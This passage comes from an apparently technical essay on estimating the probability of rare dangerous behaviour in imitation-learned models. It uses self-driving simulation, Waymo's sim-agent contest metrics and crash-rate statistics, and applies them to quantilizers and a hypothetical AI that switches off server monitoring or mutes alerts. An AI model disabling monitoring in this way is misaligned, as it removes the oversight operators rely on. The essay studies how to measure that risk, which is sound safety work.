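On new recordings from German highways, these networks had the lowest loss of any method at the 0.1%, 1%, 99% and 99.9% levels. A model that learned all the levels together was slightly better near the middle of the distribution, but its loss was 2.3 times as high at the 0.1% level and 4 times as high at the 99.9% level. Tee and colleagues suggest that this happened because levels were chosen at random during training, so very few were beyond 99.9%.

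Tee and colleagues concentrate on levels around 99%, because they didn't have enough data for accurate estimates at the levels that safety would eventually require. Knowing the extremes of a single step isn't enough to work out how likely a whole manoeuvre is. The probability that a driver's acceleration is in the top 1% for ten steps in a row is 1 in 100 if the ten steps are always extreme together, and 1 in 10²⁰ if they are independent. Real driving is somewhere in between, and they know of no exact formula for the probability. An imitator that writes plans one token at a time has the same problem.

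### What the Waymo challenge measures

The self-driving company Waymo runs a public contest for simulated drivers, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. An entry takes one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds (*UniMM*, 2025). The score depends on how probable those versions make the real outcome. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) divides the measurements into three groups: how the vehicles move, how they interact (including collisions), and where they are on the road.

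The score gives collisions extra weight, but this weighting doesn't show whether an entry's collision rate is realistic. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports that an entry's collision score mostly rises as its collision rate falls. This is expected if the recordings contain almost no collisions. A car going 30 miles per hour covers about 0.07 miles in eight seconds, so at one or two crashes per million miles, its chance of crashing in that time is about 1 in 10 million.

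If a simulated driver had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing in a scene, that would be a thousand times too high, but as in the server example, the error would barely change its log loss. With 32 simulated versions of each scene, the driver would have a 99.7% chance of not crashing in any of them.

The contest's organizers recognized part of this problem. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) notes that many entries included components to minimize collisions, which may mean that collisions are scarce in the data or that the metrics are limited. *Collision Avoidance Detour for Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting* (2023) describes one such entry. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) assumes that people have almost no collisions when it compares its simulated drivers with the top entries. That assumption is reasonable for finding drivers that crash much too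 often, but a comparison based on it can't distinguish a crash rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million.

### Exact answers about the wrong drivers

Better sampling can't correct a wrong driver model. Let x stand for everything the surrounding drivers do during a run, and f(x) for the chance that the tested car then crashes. The true crash probability is the sum of H(x)·f(x) over all x, but a simulation estimates the sum of M(x)·f(x). If the simulated drivers never do anything that real drivers couldn't, then with unlimited samples

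estimated probability / true probability = average of M(x)/H(x) over real crashes.

The proposal g doesn't appear in this formula. The test estimates the crash rate under the model M, so if M produces the behaviour behind real crashes half as often as people do, the estimate will be half the true rate, however many miles the tester simulates and however small the standard error.

O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of human driving can be estimated. They add that the search can still find dangerous situations when the driver model is inaccurate. Engineers can use these situations to improve the car without knowing how common they are.

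Simulated drivers who behave dangerously too rarely make the tested car look safer than it is, while those who crash too often usually make the test stricter. A quantilizer is different because overstating the probability of dangerous behavior does more harm than understating it.

Yan, Zou and colleagues' method of checking would suit other imitators. A tester who has corrected M with one set of human records can check it against records not used in the correction. For the server company, a tester might correct the rate at which M switches off the monitoring, then compare how often M and the engineers mute single alerts.

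The driver models are harder to adapt to maintenance plans. Zhao and colleagues could describe a lane change with three numbers and assume that similar numbers meant similar danger. We can't describe a maintenance plan with so few numbers, or assume that plans with similar descriptions are similarly dangerous.

Human records are also much better for driving. American police reported 5.7 million crashes over 2.99 trillion miles in 2013, so random variation in the count makes the rate uncertain by only about 0.04%. The server company would come closest to this if it logged every command its engineers typed. It could then count past monitoring shutdowns without asking anyone for a demonstration, but if shutdowns occur in 1 in 10 million requests, it would need a billion logged requests to find about a hundred shutdowns.

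Even then, people may behave differently around an AI system. Yan, Zou and colleagues point out that they recorded people driving among other human drivers, and that people may drive differently near an automated car.
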